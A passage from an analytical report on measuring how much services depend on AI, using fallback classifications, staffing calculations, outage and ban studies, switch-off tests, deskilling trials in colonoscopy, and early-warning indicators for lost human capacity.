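The indicator can improve while the agency's position gets worse. As AI gets cheaper and better, a team of caseworkers looks more expensive by comparison, so the agency is more likely to let them go. A supervisor watching only cost and performance would record rising substitutability throughout.

The other indicators have the same gap. The Board's figures for switching time cover switching between AI services, and its count of competitors covers AI companies and their suppliers. That is reasonable, since the Board was asking whether too many financial firms rely on too few suppliers. But the Board also notes that building generative AI models in-house would cost so much that firms must often choose between the leading suppliers' models and no generative AI at all. This suggests that the ability to work without it matters too, and none of the four indicators measures what a firm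 could deliver in that case.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, does include replacements without AI. Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that most rules on AI are about whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. A bank could satisfy all of them and still have no way to keep a service running if the system disappeared. He proposes that firms sort each AI component into one of three classes:

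- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or written rules, within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, and the service fails when the AI does.

He then combines the class with how critical the component is.

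| Tier | Criticality | Class | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan for exit, make the board aware, and work to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
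| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The main problem with using Shelby's classes to measure dependence on AI is that Tier 2 is too broad. It includes both a payments system that could switch to another supplier's model and one that could go back to written rules, but only the second could keep running if all machine learning had to stop. An analyst can avoid this problem by keeping the classes but assigning them separately for each withdrawal scenario. The first system would then be substitutable if one supplier failed and irreducible if all of them did.

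Shelby's most important claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. He accepts it only if the human route is staffed by people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. If the firm has dismantled the old process or let it decay, he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible, whatever the firm has recorded in its register.

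His example is transaction monitoring, in which a bank screens payments for signs of crime. The bank replaces its rules engine, ordinary software that flags payments matching written conditions, with a machine-learning model. The model's criticality is high because payments are a critical service. If the bank then shuts down the rules engine and has no other method that works without AI, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1.

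The model's class depends entirely on what happened to the old engine. If the engine still worked and were up to date, the same model would be degradable and in Tier 2. A review of the model's accuracy would not show this, because the model itself has not changed. Shelby says the bank must either accept this exposure openly or pay to reduce it, for instance by maintaining a set of fallback rules. Keeping the rules current is the expensive part, because criminals change their methods, and rules written three years ago may catch very little.

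In the first section's example, the bank's card payments fell to 60% of their usual level without machine learning and took a year to reach 80%. A bank that had kept good rules all along could start much closer to 80% and stay above the 70% that society needed.

A replacement also has to start in time. Shelby points out that a failing model often keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse. He describes a lender whose customers gradually change, so a credit model trained on the old ones misjudges more and more of the new ones. The service never goes down, so a tolerance set only in hours of downtime never triggers the fallback. He wants firms to decide in advance what level of error counts as failure, and to test for it. He concedes that this is harder with a rented model, because the supplier can change the version without notice.

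Shelby's cases are illustrations, and he does not count how many real fallbacks are fictional. He describes his classes as qualitative and suggests developing a score for the effort and time a substitution would take.

### Turning ratings into numbers

For each withdrawal scenario, an analyst needs three figures: the share of output the replacement can deliver, how long it takes to start, and what it costs. For work that people can do, the share comes from a simple staffing calculation:

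R = (N × H) / (V × t)

Here N is the number of qualified staff, H the hours each can work in a month, V the number of cases and t the hours each case takes without AI. If the result is above 1, there is spare capacity and R is 1.

The benefits agency decides 200,000 claims a month. Deciding them by hand, at 12 minutes each, would take 40,000 hours. A caseworker has about 130 hours a month for claims after leave, training and meetings, so the agency would need 308 caseworkers. It has 80 who are qualified, and most of them work on appeals. If it halted the appeals and moved all 80 to new claims, they could supply 10,400 hours, enough to decide 52,000 claims a month, so the agency's retained capacity is 26%.

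The agency may not need to decide every claim. If 30% are urgent, because the claimant couldn't otherwise pay for food or rent, staff would have 60,000 claims to decide each month. That would take 12,000 hours, which is still the work of 93 people. The 80 staff would leave 8,000 urgent claims undecided each month unless each of them worked an extra 20 hours, which is feasible for a few months but probably not for a year.

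This assumes they know which claims are urgent. If the AI also did the sorting, staff would have to read every claim first. At one minute each, sorting would take 3,333 hours and leave time to decide only about 35,000 urgent claims. The agency would need 118 people instead of 93. If it took claims in order of arrival instead, it would reach only about 26% of the urgent ones.

The time per claim is the least certain figure. Twelve minutes may be how long claims took when caseworkers decided them every day. If those who now handle appeals need 18 minutes, retained capacity falls from 26% to 17%. To find out, the agency can time a few dozen of them on a batch of past claims, with the AI switched off and someone checking the quality of their decisions. It should count only people who pass, since having the job title doesn't show that someone can still decide claims well.

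Ordinary software can greatly increase the number of claims the agency can decide without AI. Suppose the agency still maintains written rules that can safely decide the simplest 40% of claims, or 80,000. The remaining claims are harder, and if each takes 20 minutes, the staff can decide 31,200 of them. Together, the software and staff can decide 111,200 claims, or 56% of the total, more than double what the staff could decide alone.

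Measuring the other two kinds of replacement requires figures for time as well as share. The next table uses invented figures for the two models and assumes a 30-day withdrawal and no written rules. Staff decide claims until the replacement model is ready.

| What the agency can turn to | Share of output once running | Time to switch | Average over 30 days with 80 staff | Average over 30 days with no staff |
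|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | 0.98 | 5 days | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| A downloaded model on its own computers | 0.90 | 20 days | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| No AI | 0.26 with staff, 0 without | Immediate | 0.26 | 0 |

A manager who plans only for the loss of one supplier would see little reason to keep the staff, because they raise the average only from 0.82 to 0.86. But if every language model had to stop, the agency would have only these people to rely on. The average also doesn't show that, without staff, the agency would decide no claims for the first few days, until the new model was ready, even in the mildest scenario.

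Costs differ widely too. If a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the agency could cover urgent claims by adding 13 caseworkers to its existing 80, for about £520,000 a year. Covering every claim by hand would take 228 more people and about £9.1 million. The smaller sum would buy most of the protection that matters. Keeping all 93 practised at deciding cases unaided would cost little extra. If each spent 5% of their claims hours on this, they would handle about 3,000 claims a month, or 1.5% of the total.

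These figures can also show whether the agency has passed the point of loss. Suppose the minimum service level is all 60,000 urgent claims, or 30% of normal output. If the AI had been sorting the claims, the staff could deliver only about 18% without it. If claimants could bear the shortfall for one month but training a new caseworker took six months, the agency would be past the point of loss if all language models were withdrawn, even if it had the best possible answer in every column of a supplier register.

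Adding up such estimates for a whole country can overstate its capacity, because organisations may be counting on the same replacements. Shelby acknowledges that his classes apply to one firm at a time and that only someone with data from the whole sector can see what firms share. Suppose ten agencies like this one each plan to call back the same 100 retired caseworkers. Each would calculate that it had 180 people and a retained capacity of 59%. If they all lost AI in the same week and divided the retirees equally, each would have 90 people and a retained capacity of 29%.

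## Measuring dependence from outages, bans and switch-off tests

The benefits agency's retained capacity of 26% is a forecast based on staff numbers and an assumed time per claim. During an outage, analysts can see how much people actually get done without the AI. But the fall in output rarely equals the service's dependence, because some people postpone work until the AI returns and others switch to a rival's chatbot.

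### The calculation

An analyst estimates what output would have been without the outage, measures how far actual output fell short, and subtracts the work that people caught up on later.

Suppose a customer-support centre normally answers 1,000 enquiries an hour, and its language model fails for three hours. The centre would have answered 3,000 enquiries but answers only 1,800, a drop of 40%. Over the next few days staff deal with 900 of the 1,200 missed enquiries, or 75%, and the other 300 customers give up. The net loss is 300 out of 3,000, or 10%. If d is the drop during the outage and r is the share of the lost work that people recover later,

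net loss = d(1 − r) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10

The centre's dependence in this scenario is 0.10 if a late answer is as good as a prompt one. That may be true of questions about a parcel. On an emergency line a late answer is worth almost nothing, so the dependence would be close to 0.40.

Catching up requires spare time as well as working AI. If the centre can answer 100 enquiries an hour on top of its normal load, it needs nine hours to get through the 900. A month-long outage (160 working hours) with the same 40% drop would leave 64,000 enquiries unanswered. Clearing them at 100 an hour would take 640 working hours, or about four months, and few customers would wait that long. The share recovered therefore shrinks as outages lengthen, so a 10% loss over three hours does not imply a 10% loss over a month.

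Estimating normal output is hard because demand varies by the hour and AI services may be more likely to fail when they are busiest. Researchers usually compare output during the outage with output in the same hours on earlier days, or compare the change in output among people who lost access with the change among similar people who kept it. Economists call the second method difference-in-differences. If Italian programmers' output falls by 8% in the week of a ban, and French programmers' output falls by 5% that week because Easter is coming, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 3 percentage points.

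### Programmers under Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days from 27 March and four from 3 April. Their main measure was whether a person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day.

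They found no significant overall effect. A typical user was active on about 23% of days, and the estimated effect of the ban was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to +2.1. The data therefore rule out a fall of more than about 4% in the chance of being active over those four days. However, the chance that a user closed an issue, which means marking a reported problem as dealt with, fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4% of days.

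Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky defined as those with accounts from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, though this gain shrank afterwards, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in 2023 contained errors that beginners struggled to spot, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

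Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and got a different answer. They compared all 88,022 open-source developers on GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Italian developers' productivity, measured by combining new projects, saved changes to code and requests to merge changes, fell by 6.4% when they lost ChatGPT. Their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%, and their discussion and review of one another's work rose by 9.6% when access returned.

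On these figures, retained capacity was about 1.00 over four days and 0.94 over four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the shorter window misses the effect because software development runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That is plausible, since a programmer can spend several days finishing work that ChatGPT helped to start. But the studies used different comparison countries and measures, and they disagree about beginners, who gained most from ChatGPT in Bonabi's data. In both studies, only one country lost access, so anything else that affected Italian programmers in April 2023 would look like an effect of the ban.

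Neither figure measures what programmers would lose without any AI. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did the Claude and Bard chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which let users hide their location and get round the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so Italian programmers had written code without it until recently. The figures are a poor guide to what would happen if developers in 2026 who hand whole tasks to agents lost access to AI.

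Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, partly addressed this problem by checking whether the ban reduced AI use. They used detection software on Italian financial analysts' reports and found less AI-written text during the ban. The analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Without such a check, a small drop in output could mean that people coped without AI or that they never stopped using it.

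### Share trading while ChatGPT was down

Researchers have studied trading in the most detail, because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US share trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Lee, in the Singapore Management University article *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

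Cheng and colleagues found that the drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news. This makes it less likely that the drop was a coincidence, caused by outages happening to fall on quiet afternoons.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines how private individuals traded during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. For each of 2,340 shares, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. A placebo test showed no significant effect. The volume estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 10%, because the more than 1.5 million observations come from only 21 outages.

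An average over all investors also understates how much the users of AI depended on it. He cites surveys in which over 40% of individual investors say they use generative AI for their decisions. If they account for 40% of individuals' trading and everyone else traded as usual, the AI users cut their trading by about 14%.

Both studies measure the drop during the outage, which is d in the formula. If investors made some of the missing trades once ChatGPT came back, the net loss was smaller.

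It's also unclear whether less trading is a loss. A study by He found that prices were about 9% less volatile during outages and that trading costs fell slightly, and she argues that ChatGPT makes individuals overreact in the same way at the same time. Cheng and colleagues also found less variation in returns, but they attribute it to fewer well-informed people trading, and they conclude that ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* supports them on this point, reporting in its abstract that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. The exchanges kept matching buyers with sellers throughout, so the service that society needs from a stock market hardly depended on ChatGPT.

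WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study of individual investors' trades. The trades began to match the sentiment that AI drew from the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped matching it during outages. This is evidence that ChatGPT influenced their decisions, but the pattern would be the same whether or not they could choose shares well without it.

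### The disruptions of 2026

Most of the evidence about the 2026 outages concerns the AI companies' systems, and very little concerns their customers' work. The outages might otherwise have revealed much more than those studies did, because AI has spread a long way since then.

Claude failed for several hours on 2 June 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic's Claude AI suffered a global outage?*, Anthropic said it was investigating errors at 06:04 UTC and was still working on a fix at 09:33. Complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, peaked at just over 300. That number depends on how many people choose to complain, and it doesn't measure how much work stopped.

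Two weeks later, on 16 June, Claude failed again, but only partly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records error rates of around 10% for about two hours, first across all its Sonnet and Opus models and then on Opus 4.8 alone. Users who tried again would usually have succeeded, since three attempts in a row would all fail only about once in a thousand times if failures were independent. Researchers who treated those two hours as a full outage would find almost no effect on output and could wrongly conclude that nobody depended on Claude.

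Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes one programmer who turned to other tasks while Claude was down, because he thought writing code by hand might be slower. His choice hints at how people behave in short outages, but he is one person and the article does not estimate what he lost.

| Event | What people lost | How long | Evidence of the effect on work |
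|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban, April 2023 | ChatGPT | Four weeks | Measured: no clear overall change over four workdays (Kreitmeir and Raschky); 6.4% less output over four weeks (Bonabi and colleagues) |
| ChatGPT outages, 2023–2024 | ChatGPT | Part of a trading day | Measured: about 6% less share trading (Lee; He) |
| Claude outage, 2 June 2026 | Claude, in part | Over three hours | Anecdotal: complaints (Hindustan Times) |
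| Claude errors, 16 June 2026 | About one request in ten | Two hours | None: error rates only (Anthropic) |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nearly three weeks for Fable 5 | Anecdotal: a reported loss of access at the National Security Agency |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI faults, 3 September 2026 | Three suppliers at once | Two to three hours | Anecdotal: users' and analysts' comments |

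The export controls are a limited test of dependence on AI, even though they lasted far longer than the 2026 outages and came from a government order that customers could not foresee. Customers had used the models for only three days before the suspension, so a before-and-after comparison would have very little earlier use to draw on, and most of that would be people trying out something new. Customers could also go back to an older Claude model, so the suspension tested how much they needed the newest model, and hardly tested whether they could work without AI.

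The September faults are more informative because they gave people fewer chances to switch. Programmers would be the easiest group to study. GitHub records when they save changes, and some coding agents sign the changes they help to write. Researchers could therefore identify likely users of each supplier's agent and compare their output with that of other programmers during the same hours.

### Delay, surprise and switching

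A sound measurement of an outage shows how much a society depended on AI during that outage. Errors arise when someone uses the result to predict the effects of a different withdrawal, usually a longer or wider one.

Delay makes short outages look milder than long ones would be, as the support centre showed. It also makes it hard to tell what people could do without AI. The programmer who put off his coding may have been able to write it by hand at half the speed, but he stopped completely because he expected Claude back soon. A few days later he may have caught up on all of it. The drop in his output would then overstate how unable he was to code without Claude, and his net loss would understate it. Work that could not wait, such as urgent repairs, gives a better estimate because people had to do it by hand or not at all.

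Surprise can make a switch-off test overstate dependence. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a diary study of ten heavy users who gave up language models for four working days, participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without them. One had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others struggled to find the right search terms or felt awkward asking a colleague for help. People get better at all of this with practice, so the first day without AI exaggerates the loss from a withdrawal that comes with a year's notice, but not from one that comes without warning.

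Switching between suppliers' models hides dependence on AI as a whole, because people who switch keep working. One participant in the diary study preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok rather than consult other people. The researcher He acknowledges that her estimates probably understate the effect of generative AI if investors moved to other tools during ChatGPT's outages. Cheng, a researcher on the earlier trading study, told Lee that fears of a market shutdown from the outage of one AI tool are unwarranted because competing tools are available. That is reasonable when one supplier fails, but it was little help on 3 September 2026.

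If a share s of the affected work moves to another AI and carries on as normal, the drop an analyst observes is

d = D(1 − s)

where D is the dependence if every supplier were gone. Suppose one supplier fails for a whole eight-hour day at an invented insurer, and the output of its claims staff falls by 12%. Network logs show that 60% of the staff moved to a rival's chatbot at once and kept their normal pace. The other 40% must account for the whole drop, so their own output fell by 30%. Hour by hour, it fell by 45% in the first two hours and by 25% in the other six, once they had found their old templates.

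| Withdrawal scenario | Estimated dependence |
|---|---|
| One supplier, one day, no notice | 0.12 |
| All suppliers, one day, no notice | 0.30 |
| All suppliers, after staff have adjusted | 0.25 |

The second and third figures assume that the staff who did not switch are typical. The 0.30 figure would be too low if they were doing the simplest claims, which were easy to settle by hand, and too high if they were the least resourceful people in the office.

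Studying outages that hit several suppliers at once avoids this assumption. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe outages at one supplier from outages at several. If output falls much further when several suppliers fail than when one does, people had been switching during single-supplier outages. If it falls by about the same amount, they either had not switched or still had another AI to turn to.

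### Switch-off tests

An organisation can also remove its AI deliberately, deciding in advance how long the removal lasts, how much notice people get and which replacements they can use. This shows what would happen if the AI were gone for longer than in an accidental outage and nobody could switch to another.

UK and EU rules already require financial firms to rehearse disruptions. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to test regularly whether they can stay within their impact tolerances. The EU's DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from main systems to backups. These firms must also test their plans for leaving suppliers of critical functions. Neither set of rules requires firms to run a service without AI. A bank could pass by moving its work to a second data centre that runs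 the same model, and it does not have to publish the results.

Medical researchers have published more useful tests. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows the percentage in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

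| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Comparing the first and last columns tests whether using AI eroded the doctors' skill, and Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference for either group. Retained capacity is the last column divided by the middle one, because normal output is output with AI. It is 0.92 for the less experienced doctors and 1.02 for the experienced ones, who got no measurable help from the software and so lost nothing without it.

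That 0.92 is probably too high. After AI was removed, the less experienced doctors saw patients who were older and more often had symptoms, and polyps are more common in older people. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, almost all the improvement disappeared once the software was removed. Their adjusted odds ratios imply detection rates of about 40% with AI and 32.5% after it, for a retained capacity of about 0.81. A doctor can therefore keep all their original skill and still have a dependence of 0.19, because the baseline is the higher detection rate they reached with AI.

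The trial is small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. However, time since the first colonoscopy had no significant effect in the analysis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of 21%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall.

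The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while their centres routinely used it on others, so the study did not test full withdrawal. The Norwegian result casts some doubt on the Polish finding but does not refute it, because the Norwegian trial's 95% confidence interval includes a relative fall of up to 18% in experienced doctors' detection rate, and the two studies counted different growths. A much larger randomised trial would be needed to settle whether skill declines, and how quickly.

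Switch-off tests that rely on volunteers make going without AI look easier than it is. One student in the diary study said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. Participants also put off difficult tasks until they could use AI again, and some accepted lower-quality writing. A firm that lets its teams choose when to go without AI will also underestimate the difficulty, and it will miss the fall in quality if it counts only finished tasks. The test would be much more reliable if the firm chose teams and weeks at random, checked quality, and blocked every AI tool instead of only the main one.

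The number of teams also affects the precision of the estimate. Suppose 20 teams each work one week with AI and one without, in random order, and a team's output normally varies by about 10% from week to week. The estimated drop in output without AI would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a dependence of 0.05 from one of 0.30, but not from one of 0.10.

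A live switch-off is too dangerous for some services. A bank that turned off its fraud model for a week would risk more fraud, so it would do better to run its written rules on past payments and count the fraud they miss. Other organisations may prefer to send a small share of real cases through the fallback, but this can greatly overstate the capacity they retain. The benefits agency could route 1% of its claims, or 2,000 a month, to its 80 caseworkers. They would decide all of these on time, giving a retained capacity of 1.00, but the same 80 people would manage only 26% of the full caseload.

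The agency can use the small test to measure how long a claim takes by hand and how often caseworkers get it right, then put those figures into the staffing calculation. To check the result, it needs at least one full-volume test, perhaps for one day in one region, with staff on standby to turn the AI back on if urgent claims start to pile up.

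## Which measures give warning in time

A switch-off test may show that a service could still cope without AI, but the operator also needs to know how long that will remain true. A measure can help to save that ability only if it gives a longer warning than the time needed to rebuild it. If training replacement staff takes three years, for example, a first warning two years before the ability is lost comes too late.

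### The alarm level

Suppose retained capacity shrinks by the same share, a, each year, and rebuilding takes L years. If the operator starts rebuilding when capacity is C, capacity will have fallen to C(1 − a)^L by the time the new staff are ready. To keep that figure from dropping below the minimum service level, M, the operator has to start while C is still at or above the alarm level, A:

A = M / (1 − a)^L

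A hypothetical electricity grid operator uses AI to match supply to demand. It also employs 100 control engineers who could do this by hand and deliver its full normal output. In year 2 it stops training new engineers because the AI works well, and 15% of the remaining engineers leave each year after that. The country needs at least 60% of its normal supply. The share of normal supply that the engineers could deliver by hand in year t is 0.85^(t − 2), which falls to 0.60 at year 5.14.

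| Rebuild time | Latest date to restart training | Capacity on that date (the alarm level) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Year 4.14 | 71% |
| Two years | Year 3.14 | 83% |
| Three years | Year 2.14 | 98% |

With a three-year rebuild, the operator has to act about seven weeks after training stops, when only two of its 100 engineers have left. A switch-off test could not reliably detect so small a change, because even with 20 teams its margin of error is six or seven percentage points. With a four-year rebuild, the formula gives 115%, so the operator can never safely stop training.

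The alarm level depends heavily on how fast capacity is shrinking. If only 5% of the engineers left each year, capacity would take ten years to reach the minimum, and the alarm level for a three-year rebuild would be 70%. An operator that knows its capacity but not its rate of loss can't tell whether 85% leaves enough time to rebuild.

### Why inflows signal first

The 100 engineers are a stock, and the trainees who replace those who leave are an inflow. When the operator stops training, the inflow drops from 15 people a year to none, while the stock is still 100. A regulator who watches the trainee intake therefore gets 3.14 years of warning, just enough for a three-year rebuild. The operator probably decides to cut the training budget some months earlier, so watching budgets would give a little more time.

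Inflows are even more informative when the cut is partial. Suppose the operator reduces its intake from 15 trainees a year to eight. The number of engineers will eventually settle where departures equal arrivals, at 8 / 0.15, or about 53. That is below the 60 the country needs, but the headcount would still be 82 after three years and would take about 12 years to fall to 60. The problem is visible in the intake in the first year, because keeping at least 60 engineers requires at least 0.15 × 60 = 9 trainees a year.

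Other fallbacks have their own inflows. For a bank that keeps written fraud rules in reserve, the inflow is the work of updating them. For doctors who use AI every day, it is the number of cases they still handle without it. Maintaining each fallback takes money or time, and people usually stop spending it before the fallback fails.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The same share of engineers leaves each year. A wave of retirements would bring the loss forward.
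- The operator can recruit enough trainees, and enough experienced engineers remain to teach them.
- No trained engineers are available from elsewhere. If the operator could hire them from a neighbouring country, the rebuild time would be much shorter, unless the neighbour had also stopped training.
- The engineers who stay keep their skills. If they also lost 5% of their skill each year through lack of practice, capacity would reach 60% at year 4.39, and a three-year rebuild would be too slow from the first day.

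The last assumption is the most doubtful, and a regulator could not tell from trainee numbers alone that it had failed. The regulator would also need to count the hours engineers spend balancing the grid by hand.

Low trainee numbers can also cause false alarms, because an operator may cut training when it has more engineers than it needs. When trainee numbers fall, a regulator should test the existing stock of engineers before requiring anyone to spend money.

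### Six candidate measures

The same grid operator can serve as a test case for the measures that governments and companies use now or could soon use. The table shows when each measure would first change after training stopped.

| Measure | First change in the grid example | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | None: the operator uses AI throughout | None |
| Map of AI in critical services | None, unless someone re-estimates retained capacity | None |
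| Share of unreviewed decisions | None: an engineer approves every schedule | None |
| Substitutability rating, if it worsens when capacity falls below 80% | Year 3.37 | 1.77 years |
| Output lost in a one-day outage | Year 5.14 | None |
| Output lost in a full switch-off test, held every year | Year 3 | 2.14 years |
| Recovery time after an outage | None, or a misleading improvement | None |
| Trainee intake, for comparison | Year 2 | 3.14 years |

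AI adoption often rises years before anyone loses a skill, but it rises everywhere, so it gives false alarms. If 100 services adopt AI and ten of them let their fallbacks decay, an alarm based on adoption goes off for all 100. The alarm can also come too late, because firms may stop training workers before they adopt any AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment.

Every other measure needs a map of where critical services use AI, since a regulator who doesn't know that the grid relies on AI will not ask about the grid's engineers. But the map changes only when an organisation buys new AI. The grid operator bought none after year 2, so its entry on the map would not have changed after that.

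The share of unreviewed decisions could give early warning in a different kind of organisation, where the people who review the AI's decisions would also take over if it failed. Hurried reviewing gives them less practice, so a rising share is a sign that they are building less skill. Tests with planted errors would probably show the problem later, because recognising a bad schedule is easier than writing a good one.

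Substitutability ratings fail mainly because they are coarse. A firm that rates a service "easy" to bring back in-house has no reason to change its answer until the work becomes noticeably harder. In the example, the rating changes early enough for a one-year rebuild but not for a two-year one. Ratings that only compare AI suppliers with one another would give no warning.

Balancing the grid by hand takes 20 engineers at every hour, or 60 eight-hour shifts a day. A staff of 100 can cover that all year on normal hours, but in a one-day outage everyone can come in, so 60 engineers are enough to keep output at 100%. A one-day outage would therefore cause no loss of output until the operator had fewer than 60 engineers, the same point at which it could no longer deliver the minimum in a long outage. A full switch-off test would give earlier warning if it ran for weeks or held staff to normal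 hours. An annual test of this kind would show output of 100% at year 2 and 85% at year 3, in time for a two-year rebuild.

Recovery time, which is how long output takes to return to normal after an interruption, can even fall as dependence on AI grows. Once the AI was running again, the support centre described earlier took nine hours to clear its late enquiries. If a better model doubled the centre's spare capacity, recovery would take half as long, even if half the staff who could answer enquiries without AI had left.

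### A model of sudden collapse

The grid example assumes a steady loss, unlike the sudden collapse of skill in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint from March 2026. In its model, H is human capability, K is the AI's capability, and G is the share of tasks that people delegate to the AI, all between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − G) − βHG

dG/dt = γ(K − H)G(1 − G) + δG²(1 − G)

In the first equation, people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The small constant ε lets a person with no skill start learning, very slowly. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them are delegating. Lower skill therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further.

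The preprint simulates 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of K. Average capability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. The threshold of 0.85 is where the curve is steepest, and it shifts between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the other constants change. If real skills behaved like this, an alarm level that a regulator calculated from several years of gentle losses would be much too low.

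The evidence for the cliff is thin. In each of four fields, including colonoscopy and aviation, the preprint fits a forgetting rate to a single observed decline, and almost any model can match one number. Its equations also match well when fitted to 102 national averages from the OECD's school mathematics tests in 15 countries (R² = 0.946), but those scores fell gradually, so they do not test whether a cliff exists. The preprint describes the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

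Even the forgetting rates are uncertain. The rate for colonoscopy, 2% a week, comes from the Polish study, and the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues casts some doubt on that study. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a loss of skill of at most 18%. At 2% a week, doctors would lose that much in about ten weeks. If the Norwegian doctors used the software for longer than that, they forgot more slowly than the model assumes.

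K is attractive as a warning measure because anyone can look up how well a model does on professional exams. Using four such tests, the preprint puts K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It treats these values as upper bounds because test scores can exaggerate how well a model does real work. An alarm based on K would therefore have gone off in early 2023 for many professions at once, whether or not their members had stopped practising.

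The preprint also argues that recovery from full delegation is so slow that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries to relearn. This seems to rest on a mistake. Its supplement states that climbing from no skill to H = 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units after people stop using AI. Setting G to zero in the first equation and solving it gives

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

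With the preprint's values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, t is about 92. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which is how long complete relearning would take if it stayed at its very slow initial rate. At the preprint's baseline forgetting rate, full delegation halves a person's skill in about 23 time units, so relearning is slower than forgetting but far from impossible. The more convincing obstacle in the model is that people who have lost a skill have no reason to stop delegating while the AI still works.

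The estimates for practice without AI are more useful. With K at 0.90, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability". This means that capability ends at 0.31 instead of 0.16, not that 92% of it is preserved.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Capability that remains |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

If output were proportional to capability, a service that needed 60% of its normal output would fail even if everyone practised 40% of the time. An alternative is to keep some staff who never use AI. If 20% of staff kept their full skill and the rest fell to 0.16, the average would be 0.33, about the same as when everyone practises 20% of the time. The unaided group could also start work immediately and teach the others. This assumes that the group can resist the pressure to delegate to AI, which in the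 model grows with the number of colleagues who delegate.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

If skills can collapse suddenly, a regulator needs a warning signal before they do. *The enrichment paradox* suggests watching skill measurements for critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small shocks when it is near a tipping point. At a tipping point, a small further change would push the system into a very different state.

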